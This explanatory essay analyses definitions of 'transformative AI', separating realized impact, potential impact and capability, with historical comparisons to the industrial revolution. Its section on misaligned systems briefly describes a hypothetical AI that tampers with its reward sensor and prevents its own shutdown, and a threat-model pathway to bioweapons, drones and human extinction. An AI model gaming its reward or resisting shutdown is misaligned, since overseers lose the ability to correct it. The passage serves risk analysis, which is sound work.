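# Realized versus potential impact in definitions of transformative AI

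## What "transformative AI" means and why its definition has two versions

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on the world is as large as that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky introduced the term in 2016 at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation now called Coefficient Giving. Economists, forecasters and AI safety researchers now use it, but their definitions differ. Some require the change to happen, while others require only that the AI could cause it, so a system might meet the second kind of definition even if nobody uses it.

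### Why Karnofsky introduced the term

Open Philanthropy chooses causes partly by their importance. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) explained importance as "how many people are affected, and how deeply?" He also asked what the most extreme outcome of a cause might be, however unlikely, since one great success can make up for many failed grants. In US policy, the extreme cases had been reforms worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. He thought a larger scale was appropriate for AI, so he began with the most significant developments in history and asked whether progress in AI could compare. He expected that most causes could not.

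He defined transformative AI, "roughly and conceptually", as AI that "precipitates a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural ..." He also gave a longer, more detailed definition, but later writers usually quote the short one.

Karnofsky saw two ways for AI to cause such a transition. AI systems could become good enough at a wide range of jobs to remake the economy, or they could contribute so much to science and engineering that some other powerful technology arrived far sooner. He put aside debates about whether machines have consciousness or emotions because they had no bearing on AI's impact.

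Karnofsky compared transformative AI with three established terms, all of which define a machine's abilities relative to people's. Superintelligence, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it, is an intellect far better than humans at thinking in nearly every field. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), in Wikipedia's wording at the time, is a machine that can do any intellectual task a human can. High-level machine intelligence is a system that does most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Karnofsky meant transformative AI to be less restrictive than any of these. He expected almost anything that met one of the three definitions to count, though he noted in a footnote to the Open Philanthropy post that systems too expensive to compete with human workers might not meet his longer definition. A system could also count if it had only a few of the necessary human abilities. For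 example, an AI that read the scientific literature, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments might speed up technology as much as the industrial revolution did and still be poor at much else.

Karnofsky put the chance that someone would develop transformative AI within 20 years at at least 10%. In a second post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he explained that he treated 20 years as urgent for a philanthropist because grants that build up a field can take a very long time to produce results.

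### How large a change the term refers to

Most readers took the definition to mean something much smaller, so Karnofsky's colleague Luke Muehlhauser wrote a note to correct them, *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*. He suspected that talk of a "4th industrial revolution" was partly to blame, since people who use that phrase typically mean a far milder change. The looser usage was common. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) collected examples from Deloitte, the Brookings Institution and the White House, all of which described AI in 2018 as already transforming business or society.

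In *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment from 1000 BCE to 2000 CE to show how large a change he meant.

| Measure | What it stands for | Before about 1800 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | Physical health | 25 to 30 years | About 36 years above the earlier peak by 2000 |
| GDP per head, in 1990 international dollars | Economic well-being | 90 to 200 | 6,539 by 2000 |
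| Share of people in extreme poverty | Economic well-being | Nearly everyone | Steep fall |
| Energy captured per person per day | Power to get things done | Very slow rise | Steep rise |
| War-making capacity | Technological power | Small differences between eras | Rise that dwarfs all earlier ones |
| Share of people living in a democracy | Political freedom | Close to zero | Steep rise |

Muehlhauser included war-making capacity in his list about well-being as a proxy. He chose it because he reasoned that a society able to fly bombs around the world in hours can move people and goods just as fast, and because historians have recorded war unusually well.

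No other event in recorded history bent these curves in a comparable way. By his estimate, the Black Death killed about 9.7% of the world's population, and life expectancy soon returned to roughly its old level. For comparison, he also considered a universal cure for cancer. It would be an enormous benefit, but it would add 2.83 years to life expectancy in the United States, less than a tenth of the gain in the table's first row.

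Muehlhauser acknowledged gaps in the data. He found no long-run figures for happiness or social ties. The energy and war-making estimates cover only the leading regions of East and West, and he drew the early lines for life expectancy and poverty as gentle slopes to match what historians believe. He also assumed that the industrial revolution caused the bend, though he said this was quite plausibly wrong. These problems have little effect on the comparison of sizes. If income per head before 1800 had been double the highest estimate in the table, it would still have risen about sixteenfold by 2000.

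GDP per head rose slowly at first, reaching only 300 dollars by 1850 and 679 by 1900. A person living through the early decades would have seen little of this rise, even if most of the eventual impact was already "locked in", or practically certain to follow, as Muehlhauser suggested in a footnote. A transformative change can also be harmful. Muehlhauser applied the word to a catastrophe that would return humanity to pre-industrial conditions, and to one that would kill everybody.

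### Realized impact, potential impact and capability

Karnofsky's definition uses the verb "precipitates", so an AI that nobody deploys would not qualify. In the same post, he wrote that a leap in AI surveillance might or might not count, depending on how it played out. In both passages, whether an AI is transformative depends on what happens as a result of it. But he also wrote that a transformative system needs only "sufficient ability to bring about major changes in the world", which a system could have without ever using it. The post that introduced the term therefore supports both readings.

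Vaccines illustrate the difference. Someone who praises a new vaccine during an epidemic might mean that it ended the epidemic. They might mean that it could end the epidemic if enough people took it, which can be true even if every dose is still in storage. Or they might mean that volunteers in a trial produced antibodies after the injection, which describes the vaccine's effect on the volunteers but not on the epidemic.

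All of these claims have real counterparts. In *Vaccines work… and do not cause autism*, Pariente (2025) recalled that vaccination has eradicated two viruses, smallpox and the cattle disease rinderpest. She also described people dying of measles in a growing American outbreak, even though cheap and effective vaccines that could have prevented those deaths were readily available.

Definitions of transformative AI divide in the same way:

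- A realized version is a definition that an AI meets only if the transition happens because of it. It corresponds to the vaccine that ended the epidemic.
- A potential version is a definition that an AI meets if it could bring about the transition under some stated or assumed conditions, even if it never does. It corresponds to the vaccine that could end the epidemic if people took it.
- A capability definition names tasks that a system can perform, at a stated quality and cost, and leaves out effects on the world. It corresponds to the antibodies in the trial.

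In a potential version, the meaning of "could" depends on assumptions called background conditions, such as how widely people would use the AI, how long they would have to adopt it, what it would cost and whether the law would permit it. It also depends on a reference world, which is the date and state of the economy in which we imagine releasing the AI. A system able to transform the economy of 2016 might add little to a later economy that already had a hundred systems like it.

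Medicine has separate words for part of this distinction. *The public health value of vaccines beyond efficacy* distinguishes efficacy, how well a treatment performs under ideal and controlled conditions, from effectiveness, how well it performs in the real world. Vaccine efficacy is one minus the ratio of the infection risk among vaccinated trial participants to the risk among unvaccinated ones. If 100 of 1,000 unvaccinated participants are infected and 10 of 1,000 vaccinated participants are, the efficacy is 90%. It is still 90% if the public then refuses the vaccine and the epidemic continues.

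Writers on AI have tended to use the term "transformative AI" for different things. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone compared four definitions, including Karnofsky's. Allan Dafoe's covered advanced AI that "could lead to radical changes in welfare, wealth or power", which is a definition by potential impact. Michael Horowitz defined transformative AI by capability, placing it somewhere between a system with one narrow task and a superintelligence. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone objected that all four were vague, for instance about which changes would count as radical. The difference between Karnofsky's "precipitates" and Dafoe's "could lead to" can matter just as much, because it determines whether an unused system counts.

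*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) treats two different definitions as equivalent. It defines transformative AI as algorithms that let machines do every economically valuable task better than humans and that would, "if implemented", fully automate human labour, then quotes Karnofsky's short definition as a restatement. Algorithms that no firm adopted would meet the first definition but not Karnofsky's, because they would not set off a revolution. An AI confined to laboratory science could set one off, as Karnofsky imagined, without being able to do most people's jobs. The paper also reports that AI's capabilities have grown rapidly, while its economic effects have so far been disappointing outside a few uses such as coding. Given this gap, people using different definitions can disagree about whether the same system is transformative.

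Karnofsky wanted "transformative AI" to be a looser term than AGI, but *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) sets a somewhat higher standard for it than for AGI, because the technology must also be widely applicable in the economy.

Economists have a practical reason to define a technology separately from its effects. For a conference in September 2025, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek asked contributors to assume that a technology like a "country of geniuses in a data center" existed and to work out the consequences (*Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*). A definition based on realized impact would have assumed the largest consequence from the start. One contributor, Ben Jones, argued that physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption would limit the speed of innovation even with unlimited machine intelligence.

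A term such as AGI can be defined by capability or by economic effect. METR's *AGI*, an explainer by a group that evaluates AI systems, gives the term's common meaning as matching or exceeding humans on the vast majority of cognitive tasks, which is a capability definition. It also lists definitions based on economic effect, including 100 billion dollars in profits and 10% growth in world GDP. The word "potential" can also refer to capability rather than potential impact. A summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute lists "Focus on Potential, not Deployment" among the principles behind Google DeepMind's levels of AGI, but those levels grade a system by its performance and generality.

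In its entry on the term, the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, distinguishes AGI and superintelligence, which refer to what an AI can do, from transformative AI, which refers to its effects on humanity. The potential version fits neither category well, because it mentions effects but does not require any. This raises the question of whether it reduces to a capability definition. Once a writer has fixed the background conditions and the reference world, it can seem that only the system's abilities determine whether it qualifies. But Jones's bottlenecks suggest that the same abilities could transform one economy and not another.

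### Misaligned systems and threat models

The choice between versions also affects how people describe danger from AI. A misaligned AI system pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. Developers often train AI systems with a numerical reward, such as the score in a video game. In an example from Karnofsky's second 2016 post, a capable enough system outside a game might get the maximum reward by tampering with the sensor that reports it and preventing anyone from switching the system off.

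A threat model is a step-by-step account of how an AI system could cause a catastrophe. For deliberate misuse, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the aim as "realistic descriptions of the most plausible pathways to harm", so that developers know which capabilities to test for. The same method applies to misaligned systems. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a path from a work of fiction, in which a company deploys a superintelligent AI, the AI creates biological weapons and builds drones, and humanity dies out.

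A prerequisite is something that must be true of a system or its situation before a step in a threat model can occur. Skill at biology, for example, would be a prerequisite for the step involving weapons. Other prerequisites have little to do with skill, such as access to outside systems, which the same software may have at one company but not at another. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists autonomy, access to outside systems, persistence and strategic competence alongside capability, and notes that their relevance varies from one path to another.

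It is also unclear which version, if either, can specify what a misaligned system must be able to do to cause a catastrophe. Karnofsky recognized that "transformative" was not enough by itself, writing that a globally catastrophic accident made sense only for certain kinds of AI, not for everything he would count as transformative. The question is harder because the catastrophe could come at different times relative to large economic change. METR warns that AI systems that automate major corporate, military or governmental functions would have power and resources to misuse if they were misaligned, and in that case much economic change comes before the catastrophe. In the drone scenario, the catastrophe may itself be the first effect on the world as large as the industrial revolution.

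## How to tell which version a definition states

Definitions of transformative AI often come in two parts: a short headline and a more detailed clause that the writer relies on for forecasts, survey questions or models. The two parts can state different versions, so a reader who stops at the headline may misunderstand the forecast that follows. Five questions help to identify the version:

1. Is the verb actual, such as "precipitates" or "causes", or modal, such as "could", "capable of" or "powerful enough to"?
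2. Is the subject one system, a set of systems or a whole technology?
3. What conditions does the definition state?
4. Is there a more detailed clause that the writer uses in practice?
5. Do the headline and that clause agree?

### How to answer the questions

A verb with no modal, such as "precipitates," usually indicates a realized version. After a modal expression such as "capable of," the version depends on what comes next. An effect, as in "capable of transforming the economy," indicates a potential version, while a task, as in "capable of writing software," indicates a capability definition. A few extra words can also turn a realized version into a potential one. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, quoted Karnofsky's phrase about precipitating a transition, but wrote that AI this century was likely to be "sufficiently transformative to" precipitate one, which a system could be without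 ever precipitating a transition.

The subject of a definition matters because a set of systems can do things that no single member can. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 and received 164 complete responses. They asked when AI would be able to do 90% of the tasks that people do for pay. The median respondent saw a 50% chance of this within 25 years if many specialised systems could share the work, and within 32.5 years if a single, broadly capable system had to do it. If the subject is a whole technology, the definition may not apply to individual systems at all. Steam power, for example, helped to cause the industrial revolution, but no single steam engine did. It would therefore be hard to use such a definition in a safety policy that covers one AI model at a time.

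The conditions in a definition can concern the AI system or the world. A requirement that the AI work without human help, or cost no more than a human worker, concerns the system's performance and fits easily into a capability definition. "If implemented", in the definition by Growiec and colleagues, concerns the world. It indicates a potential version, because it would be redundant in a definition that already required people to use the AI.

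To find the clause that a writer uses in practice, look for whatever decides individual cases. This might be the wording of a survey question, the rule for settling a forecast or a parameter in a model. Growiec and colleagues, for example, calculate the total cognitive input to the economy, S, from human cognitive work, H, and AI:

S = (βH^ω + (1 − β)AI^ω)^(1/ω)

Here β is a weight between 0 and 1, and ω measures how easily AI can substitute for people. If ω is negative, S falls to zero as human work falls to zero, however much AI there is. If ω is above 0 and at most 1, AI alone can supply the whole input. The economists equate this case with a world that has transformative AI. People might still do plenty of work in that world, so this condition concerns only whether AI could replace them.

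If a statute uses the term "transformative AI", a judge may decide what it means. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* (Maas, 2023) noted that courts in many jurisdictions interpret legal terms by their ordinary meaning. A court might therefore read the term differently from the experts who proposed it.

A reader can check whether the headline and the clause match by applying each to two imaginary systems, one that is highly capable but never used and one that has limited abilities but transforms the world. If either system qualifies under one part but not the other, the two parts do not match.

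A definition's headline and clause can also stop matching over time. Maas described how the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers" in the 1990s, with an initial threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers improved so quickly that the government had to update the threshold six times within a decade. A definition that relies on a fixed list of tasks could become outdated in the same way.

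### Karnofsky's longer definition

Karnofsky gave a second, longer definition in 2016 because his short one left "a great deal of room for judgment". Under the longer definition, AI is transformative if it fits at least one of three descriptions:

- The science clause covers AI systems "capable of fulfilling all the necessary functions of human scientists", without human help, in developing another technology. That technology must be one that "ultimately becomes widely credited" as the main driver of a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution.
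- The jobs clause covers AI systems "capable of performing tasks" that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or earned more than half of its wages. They must do so without help and at roughly the cost of employing people.
- The AI technology clause covers surveillance, autonomous weapons or other technology centred on AI that becomes "sufficiently advanced to be the most significant driver" of such a transition.

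The jobs clause is a capability definition because its verb is modal and it specifies tasks and a cost but no effect on the world. Karnofsky added that AI with these abilities would probably be enough for a major economic transformation, but a system could satisfy the clause even if that prediction turned out to be wrong. The clause's two measures, jobs and wages, can also give different results because pay varies so much between countries. An AI that did only well-paid office work might cover half of the world's wages but far fewer than half of its jobs.

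The science clause mixes the potential and realized versions. The AI needs only the ability to do the research. Karnofsky pointed out that human scientists might still work alongside it, and that together they might make faster progress. But the technology it develops must come to be seen as the main driver of a transition. An AI that could invent a cheap source of energy would not qualify on that basis if the energy source never changed the world. Nobody could confirm that an AI met this clause until the transition had happened and people had formed a view of what caused it.

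Suppose an AI is able to invent the new energy source, but human scientists invent it first without the AI's help, and the energy source transforms the economy. Read literally, the science clause would still count the AI as transformative. Karnofsky probably did not intend this, since he expected such systems to speed up research dramatically.

The AI technology clause is less clear. "Sufficiently advanced to be" the main driver might mean that the technology could drive a transition, or that it does. The second, realized reading seems more likely, because Karnofsky used "capable of" in the other two clauses but not in this one. That reading also fits his remark that a leap in surveillance might or might not count.

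The science and jobs clauses both refer to "AI systems" without specifying whether one system must have all the abilities or several could share them. The conditions about cost and human help concern performance. None of the three clauses states how widely or for how long people would have to use the AI.

Karnofsky wrote that "neither of the two definitions strictly implies the other", although he thought anything meeting the longer one would "quite likely" meet the short one. If a country's laws kept an AI out of every workplace, the AI could still satisfy the longer definition's jobs clause, but it would cause no transition and so fail the short definition. Conversely, the AI in Karnofsky's example, which reads papers and designs experiments, would meet the short definition if it sped up technology enough. But if it needed people to run the experiments, it would arguably fail the longer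 definition's science clause, because it could not do all of a scientist's work unaided.

The rest of Karnofsky's post, including his forecast of at least a 10% chance within 20 years, uses the longer definition. Much of his evidence was also about capability. He cited a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom in which researchers estimated when AI would be able to do most human professions. Their median date for a 10% chance was 2024, and the mean was 2034. He gave more weight to discussions with technical advisers about whether progress on a few research problems could bring AI up to human performance in many fields. Neither source included an estimate of how quickly the world would adopt such systems.

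Muehlhauser used both kinds of language when he later restated Karnofsky's view. His main text described a reasonable chance of AI "precipitating such a massive transition" in the next several decades. His footnote gave at least a 10% chance that transformative AI "will be developed by 2036". The development and the transition could happen many years apart. If a developer completed a system in 2035 that met the jobs clause, but the economy took until 2060 to change, transformative AI would have been developed by 2036 under that clause, even though the transition had not yet happened.

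### Definitions from 2018 to 2026

Maas reviewed 101 definitions of terms for advanced AI and separated terms about effects on society from terms about critical capabilities, placing "transformative AI" in the first group. That fits most headline definitions of the term, but many writers turn to capability when they need something to measure.

The table below applies the five questions to eight sources. One is a survey of 2,000 American adults that Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe reported for the Center for the Governance of AI in 2019. Another is a guide to the term by Convergence Analysis, a group that plans for different AI scenarios. A third, Forethought's essay *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), discusses which changes from AI will come first. A fourth, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), models AI's possible effects on the US economy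 up to 2030.

| Source | Headline wording | Version in the headline | What the writers use in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafoe | "could lead to radical changes in welfare, wealth, or power" | Potential, with no stated conditions | Forecasts of AI that beats all humans at all tasks |
| Zhang and Dafoe, quoted by Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone | "may be as profound as the industrial revolution" | Ambiguous | A survey question about machines able to do almost all economically relevant tasks |
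| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | "significantly transforms society by replacing humans" | Realized | Survey questions about the share of paid tasks AI could feasibly do |
| Convergence Analysis | "causes significant, irreversible changes" | Realized | The share of tasks that AI automates, and a separate date of development |
| Alignment Forum | "precipitates a transition" | Realized | Karnofsky's longer definition, which is mixed |
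| Forethought | "AI will be transformative" | Realized, with no minimum size | The likely order of many different changes |
| Growiec and colleagues | "if implemented, fully automate human labor" | Potential, if people implement it | A model in which AI can do all essential tasks alone |
| Korinek and colleagues | "transformative effects" | Realized | Separate parameters for AI's capability and its use |

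The conference survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues has one of the clearest mismatches between a definition and the question asked. Their definition requires AI to replace humans in at least half of economically useful work, but their questionnaire left out the term and asked what AI could feasibly do. The median respondent thought that AI could already do 21.5% of paid tasks in 2018, not that it had replaced people in that share of work. The paper still presents its charts as timelines for "transformative societal change". To get such a timeline from the answers, a reader would have to add an estimate of how long employers would take to adopt the technology.

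Convergence Analysis defines transformative AI (TAI) by the changes it causes, but one of its headings reads "The date that TAI is developed is not the date TAI transforms society". Since an AI that has not yet caused any changes does not seem to meet the definition, the heading looks contradictory unless the development date is when developers finished the system that later transformed society. Similarly, a biographer can write that the inventor of the telephone went to school in Edinburgh, even though he had not yet invented it. Under this interpretation, the definition is consistent, but nobody could know on the development date that the system met it.

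The Alignment Forum entry treats transformative AI as a term about effects, but it quotes all three clauses of Karnofsky's longer definition, two of which begin with capabilities. According to a footnote, the Center for the Governance of AI reused his short definition in 2018. Dafoe's research agenda for the centre that year quotes the short definition but adopts a different one. It calls changes as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution "revolutionary impacts" and reserves "transformative" for impacts of "intermediate magnitude". Dafoe's definition differs from Karnofsky's in the size of the impact as well as in the verb.

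Dafoe recognised that a broader term might draw attention away from the most important impacts, but he preferred it partly because it would keep researchers alert to developments that seem small at first. He noted that the first steam engines would not have looked revolutionary to most people. This is also a reason to use a modal verb, since a definition that required the impact to have already happened would have excluded those engines when they were new.

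The two recent works on AI's effects distinguish capability from impact. Forethought's essay applies "transformative" to changes ranging from faster medical research to mass unemployment, and separates the technical requirements for a change from the time the change would take to reshape the world. The essay sets no minimum size, so a reader cannot use it to determine whether a particular change is large enough to count.

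In Korinek and colleagues' model, the share of work done with AI is m × d, where m is the share of tasks that AI can affect and d is how widely people use it for those tasks. For mid-2026 they set m at 0.14 and d at 0.10, which gives 1.4%. In their extreme scenario for 2030, m is 0.5 and d is 0.6, so people do 30% of tasks with AI. The economy is then 32% larger than it would have been without AI, and this is the only scenario they describe as transformative. If m rose to 0.5 but d stayed at 0.10, the share would be 5%, close to the 4% in their modest scenario. With m at 0.5, a definition based on capability could treat the AI as the same whether d is 0.10 or 0.6, but a definition based on realized impact could not.

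### Ambiguous wording

Zhang and Dafoe's wording is the hardest in the table to classify. It refers to systems "whose long-term impacts may be as profound as the industrial revolution". "May" could describe what the systems are capable of, which would make this a potential version. It could also express uncertainty about what they will do. The definition might then cover only systems whose impacts turn out to be that profound, or any system whose impacts could be that profound as far as anyone knows.

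Suppose a developer builds a very powerful system and destroys it before anyone can use it. The system was transformative if "may" refers to its power, but not if the definition requires the impacts to happen. If "may" means "as far as anyone knows", the system was transformative only until the developer destroyed it, even though its abilities never changed before then. Dafoe's "could lead to" has the same ambiguity, but the potential reading is more natural there because "could lead to" usually describes what something is able to cause.

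The survey does not resolve the question because its respondents forecast a capability, whichever way one reads the definition of transformative AI. They gave forecasts for high-level machine intelligence, which the Center for the Governance of AI defined as machines able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. The median respondent put the chance of this by 2028 at 54%. An explicit condition in the definition, such as "if people used them widely", would show that it means potential impact. A rule that nobody can classify a system until its impacts have occurred would show that it means realized impact. A writer could also make the meaning clear by stating whether the destroyed system counts.

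## How to write a definition that requires realized impact

Karnofsky's short definition requires realized impact but is too vague to settle disputed cases. To make it precise, a writer has to specify how large the change must be, how much of it AI must cause, and at what point in a long transition the definition is met.

### How large the change must be

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, converted "comparable to the industrial revolution" into a growth rate. World output grew by roughly 0.1% a year before 1700 and roughly 1% a year after 1850, a tenfold acceleration, so she required transformative AI to make the world economy grow ten times as fast as it does now. She also assumed that people would use the AI wherever it was profitable, which makes hers a definition of potential impact. To define realized impact instead, a writer can drop that assumption and require that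 growth actually rise tenfold.

An economy that grows at a constant annual rate g doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, which gives these doubling times:

| Acceleration | Doubling time before | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% (industrial revolution) | About 690 years | About 70 years |
| 2% to 20% | 35 years | 3.8 years |
| 3% to 30% | 23 years | 2.6 years |

Some futures with very fast economic growth would miss this threshold. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) takes 2.07% a year as the historical growth trend, so a tenfold rise would mean 20.7%. In one of its scenarios, growth climbs steadily to 18% by 2045. The world economy would then be more than six times as large as 20 years earlier and doubling about every four years, but the AI responsible would not qualify as transformative.

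"Comparable" could also refer to the rise in percentage points, which was only 0.9 in the industrial revolution. That threshold is far too low, because an ordinary technology boom could match it. In *Understanding AI and Productivity*, the economist Syverson (2026) estimates that past general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, raised annual productivity growth by 1 to 1.5 points for a decade or two, though his figures are for productivity rather than total output.

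A writer can also choose a smaller multiple. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) requires productivity growth of at least three to five times its historical average, according to Wladawsky-Berger's blog (2025). US output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year in the 2010s, so with that rate as the baseline, the threshold would be 4.5% to 7.5% a year.

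Whatever the rate, the definition should state how long it must last. US productivity rose and fell sharply during the Covid pandemic, and Syverson thinks most of this movement was a measurement artefact. Averaging the rate over five or ten years would keep a short swing like this from determining whether AI counts as transformative.

A growth figure also leaves out much of what made the industrial revolution important. GDP per head is only one of the six measures Muehlhauser charted, and it does not directly capture military power or political control. He thought worldwide authoritarian rule could be a transformative change for the worse without killing a billion people, and output might keep growing under it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone observe that nuclear weapons transformed warfare and international relations, although few people would class them as a general-purpose technology.

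Growth can diverge from well-being too. According to a London School of Economics blog post (LSE, 2022), rising material living standards in early industrial England did not necessarily bring workers better health or shorter hours. GDP may also miss some of AI's benefits. In the conference volume that Agrawal and colleagues introduced, Coyle and Poquiz argue that GDP omits free digital goods and quality improvements in personalised services.

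A writer can add an alternative to the growth test, such as a change in life expectancy, military capacity or political freedom as large as the one after 1800. This would cover more of what "transformative" is supposed to mean, but it would give people more to argue about.

### How much of the change AI must cause

Karnofsky's wording uses several standards of causation. "Precipitates" suggests a trigger, which could be a small part of the cause. "Most significant driver" requires AI to matter more than any other single factor. "Widely credited" depends on what people come to believe. A stricter definition might require AI to cause the transition alone.

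Steam power would fail the strictest standard. Heron of Alexandria built a working steam engine in antiquity, but no industrial revolution followed. Muehlhauser suggests that other necessary factors were missing. Historians disagree about what those factors were but seem to agree that there were several. Steam transformed Britain together with factories, railways and the institutions that supported them. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone found no consensus that any single technology has caused a change on this scale by itself.

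Steam might not even count as the most significant driver. The economic historian Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimated its contribution with growth accounting, which divides economic growth among its sources:

ΔY/Y = s_K(ΔK/K) + s_L(ΔL/L) + ΔA/A

Here Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, and s_K and s_L are the shares of national income that go to capital and labour. The last term, growth in A, is the part of output growth that extra capital and labour do not explain, and economists usually treat it as productivity growth. Crafts separated steam engines from other capital and used the falling cost of steam power to estimate the productivity gain. Between 1870 and 1910, for example, the annual cost of one horsepower fell from £7.9 to £4.0 in 1900 prices. Across 9.66 million horsepower, the lower cost saved about £37.7 million, or 1.84% of GDP, which is only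 0.05% a year over the 40 years.

Steam's contribution was very small before 1830. By then, six decades after James Watt patented his improved engine, steam power had only just caught up with water power, and steam engines made up about 1.5% of Britain's capital.

Crafts warned that these figures do not show how much slower growth would have been without the technology. Without steam, investors might have built more water mills and canals, and the economy might have lost little. If they had instead invested less overall, it might have lost a great deal. A definition that requires "the largest share of growth" therefore sets a different test from one that requires "growth that would not have happened otherwise", and a technology could meet either one without meeting the other.

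AI already presents the same difficulty on a small scale. US output per hour has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, up from 1.5% in the 2010s. In August 2026 Syverson could not tell whether AI was responsible. The acceleration began while investment in AI was still small relative to the economy, and it coincided with a burst of job changes and new businesses during the pandemic. When he compared sectors, productivity growth tended to speed up more in those that had adopted more AI, but the relationship was weak enough to be chance. Leaving out retail, which sped up a lot with little AI, more than doubled the correlation, though he cautioned that there was no good reason to exclude that sector.

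If world economic growth reached 20%, chance and business churn would no longer be plausible explanations. The remaining possible explanation besides AI would be other technologies that arrived at the same time, such as a cheap new source of energy.

The definition should also specify whether one system must cause the change or many systems can cause it together. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone describe AI as a method that produces a cluster of technologies, including language processing, computer vision and robotic learning. If the subject of the definition is "AI", the whole cluster counts as one cause. If it is "an AI system", a strict counterfactual test can give an absurd result. Suppose five companies sell similar systems that together transform the economy. If any one company's system had not existed, its customers would have bought from the other four, so no single system made much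 difference. Using "AI systems, taken together" as the subject avoids this problem.

For most purposes, a definition can require that without AI systems, taken together, the transition would not have happened within a set period, such as 50 years. This allows for other necessary causes, such as electricity, without requiring anyone to rank them.

### Which moment counts

The industrial revolution has several possible dates, depending on the rule:

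| Rule | Date | What someone has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| First cause | 1769, when Watt patented his engine | That the transition began with this invention |
| Point of no return | Perhaps 1810 | That little could have stopped the transition after this date |
| Completed change | After 1850, when world growth had reached about 1% a year | That growth had risen enough, and why |

The first rule picks out a particular invention, but the choice can be arbitrary. Thomas Newcomen's steam engines came before Watt's, which used less than half as much coal. With AI, people could argue over whether the first cause was a commercial product, the model behind it or the research that made the model possible. The wait for confirmation can also be long. Crafts put the lag between Watt's engine and its major impact on productivity at about 80 years in 2003, and at about 100 years in the published version,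 *Steam as a general purpose technology* (2004).

"Completed" also needs a definition, because most of the rise in GDP per head came after 1900. The rule is clearer if "completed" means that growth has passed the threshold, even if most of the gains are still to come.

The point of no return comes from a footnote about "locked in" impact in Muehlhauser's note for Open Philanthropy. He saw a decent chance that AI developments would more or less lock in a transformative impact within the next few decades, even if the impact came later. As an illustration, he suggested, without arguing for the date, that the impact of the industrial revolution "may have been essentially guaranteed by 1810".

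A definition based on locked-in impact falls between the realized and potential versions. A powerful system in storage would not meet it, because the transition is not yet practically certain. A system whose spread nobody could realistically stop might meet it before growth had changed. Such a definition could suit a philanthropist or a government that wants to influence the outcome, because once the impact is locked in, they can no longer prevent it.

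Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use "lock-in" differently, to mean the difficulty of abandoning a technology already in wide use. Their example is the QWERTY keyboard, patented in 1878. Both "lock-in" in this sense and their phrase "practically irreversible change" concern whether people can undo a change, while Muehlhauser's footnote concerns whether they can still prevent one.

The example of 1810 shows how hard this is to judge, because an observer at the time would have had little evidence. Even by 1820, output per worker in Britain was only about 16% higher than in 1770, and real earnings were about 12% higher, according to *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020). The first major railway scheme opened in 1830, and high-pressure steam engines became economical in textile mills only after the invention of a better boiler in the early 1840s. To know in 1810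 that the transition was certain, the observer would have needed to know that these inventions, or good substitutes, were coming.

Hindsight alone doesn't show whether the transition was already certain in 1810. It must have been possible then, since it did happen, but it could still have depended on luck. To rule that out, a historian would have to work out what would have followed if Britain had lost a major war, or if nobody had built the railways. Historians also disagree about which factors the industrial revolution needed, so they cannot easily say when the last one was in place.

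Muehlhauser recognised a similar problem elsewhere in his research, when he considered whether some earlier disaster might have prevented an industrial revolution that was about to begin. He accepted that this was possible, but thought such claims very difficult to assess.

The locked-in version is therefore harder to check than realized impact itself. A writer can make it easier to check by also requiring that the transition eventually happens, and using the point of no return only to set the date. A mistake about when the outcome became certain would then change the date, but not whether the AI counted as transformative. It would also help to define "practically certain" as a probability, such as 95%, and to list any events to disregard, such as a nuclear war.

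### Strengths and the main cost

With these choices made, a definition might read: "AI systems, taken together, are transformative once world output has grown by an average of at least 20% a year for five years, if this would not have happened within 50 years without them."

Like Karnofsky's short definition, this one could apply to a single general system or to thousands of specialised ones. It also doesn't depend on which year's tasks the writer chooses, as definitions based on a share of human tasks do. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal point out in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a draft from 2024, that people have probably already automated more than 80% of the tasks that humans performed in 1800.

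The definition also doesn't require anyone to imagine how widely people would use a system under better conditions, though the words "without them" still involve one hypothetical.

It seems better to keep the hypothetical in the definition and accept that some cases will be uncertain. A writer could remove it by asking only whether experts widely credit AI with the change, but expert opinion can shift long after the event. In 1981 Charles Feinstein estimated that British productivity growth rose from 0.2% a year before 1800 to 1.3% between 1800 and 1830. The later estimates that Crafts used in 2003 averaged only 0.3% for 1780 to 1830.

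The main drawback is that nobody can confirm that the definition applies until after the change. For example, if the definition requires the world economy to grow 20% a year for five years, the economy would be about two and a half times as large by the time anyone could confirm it.

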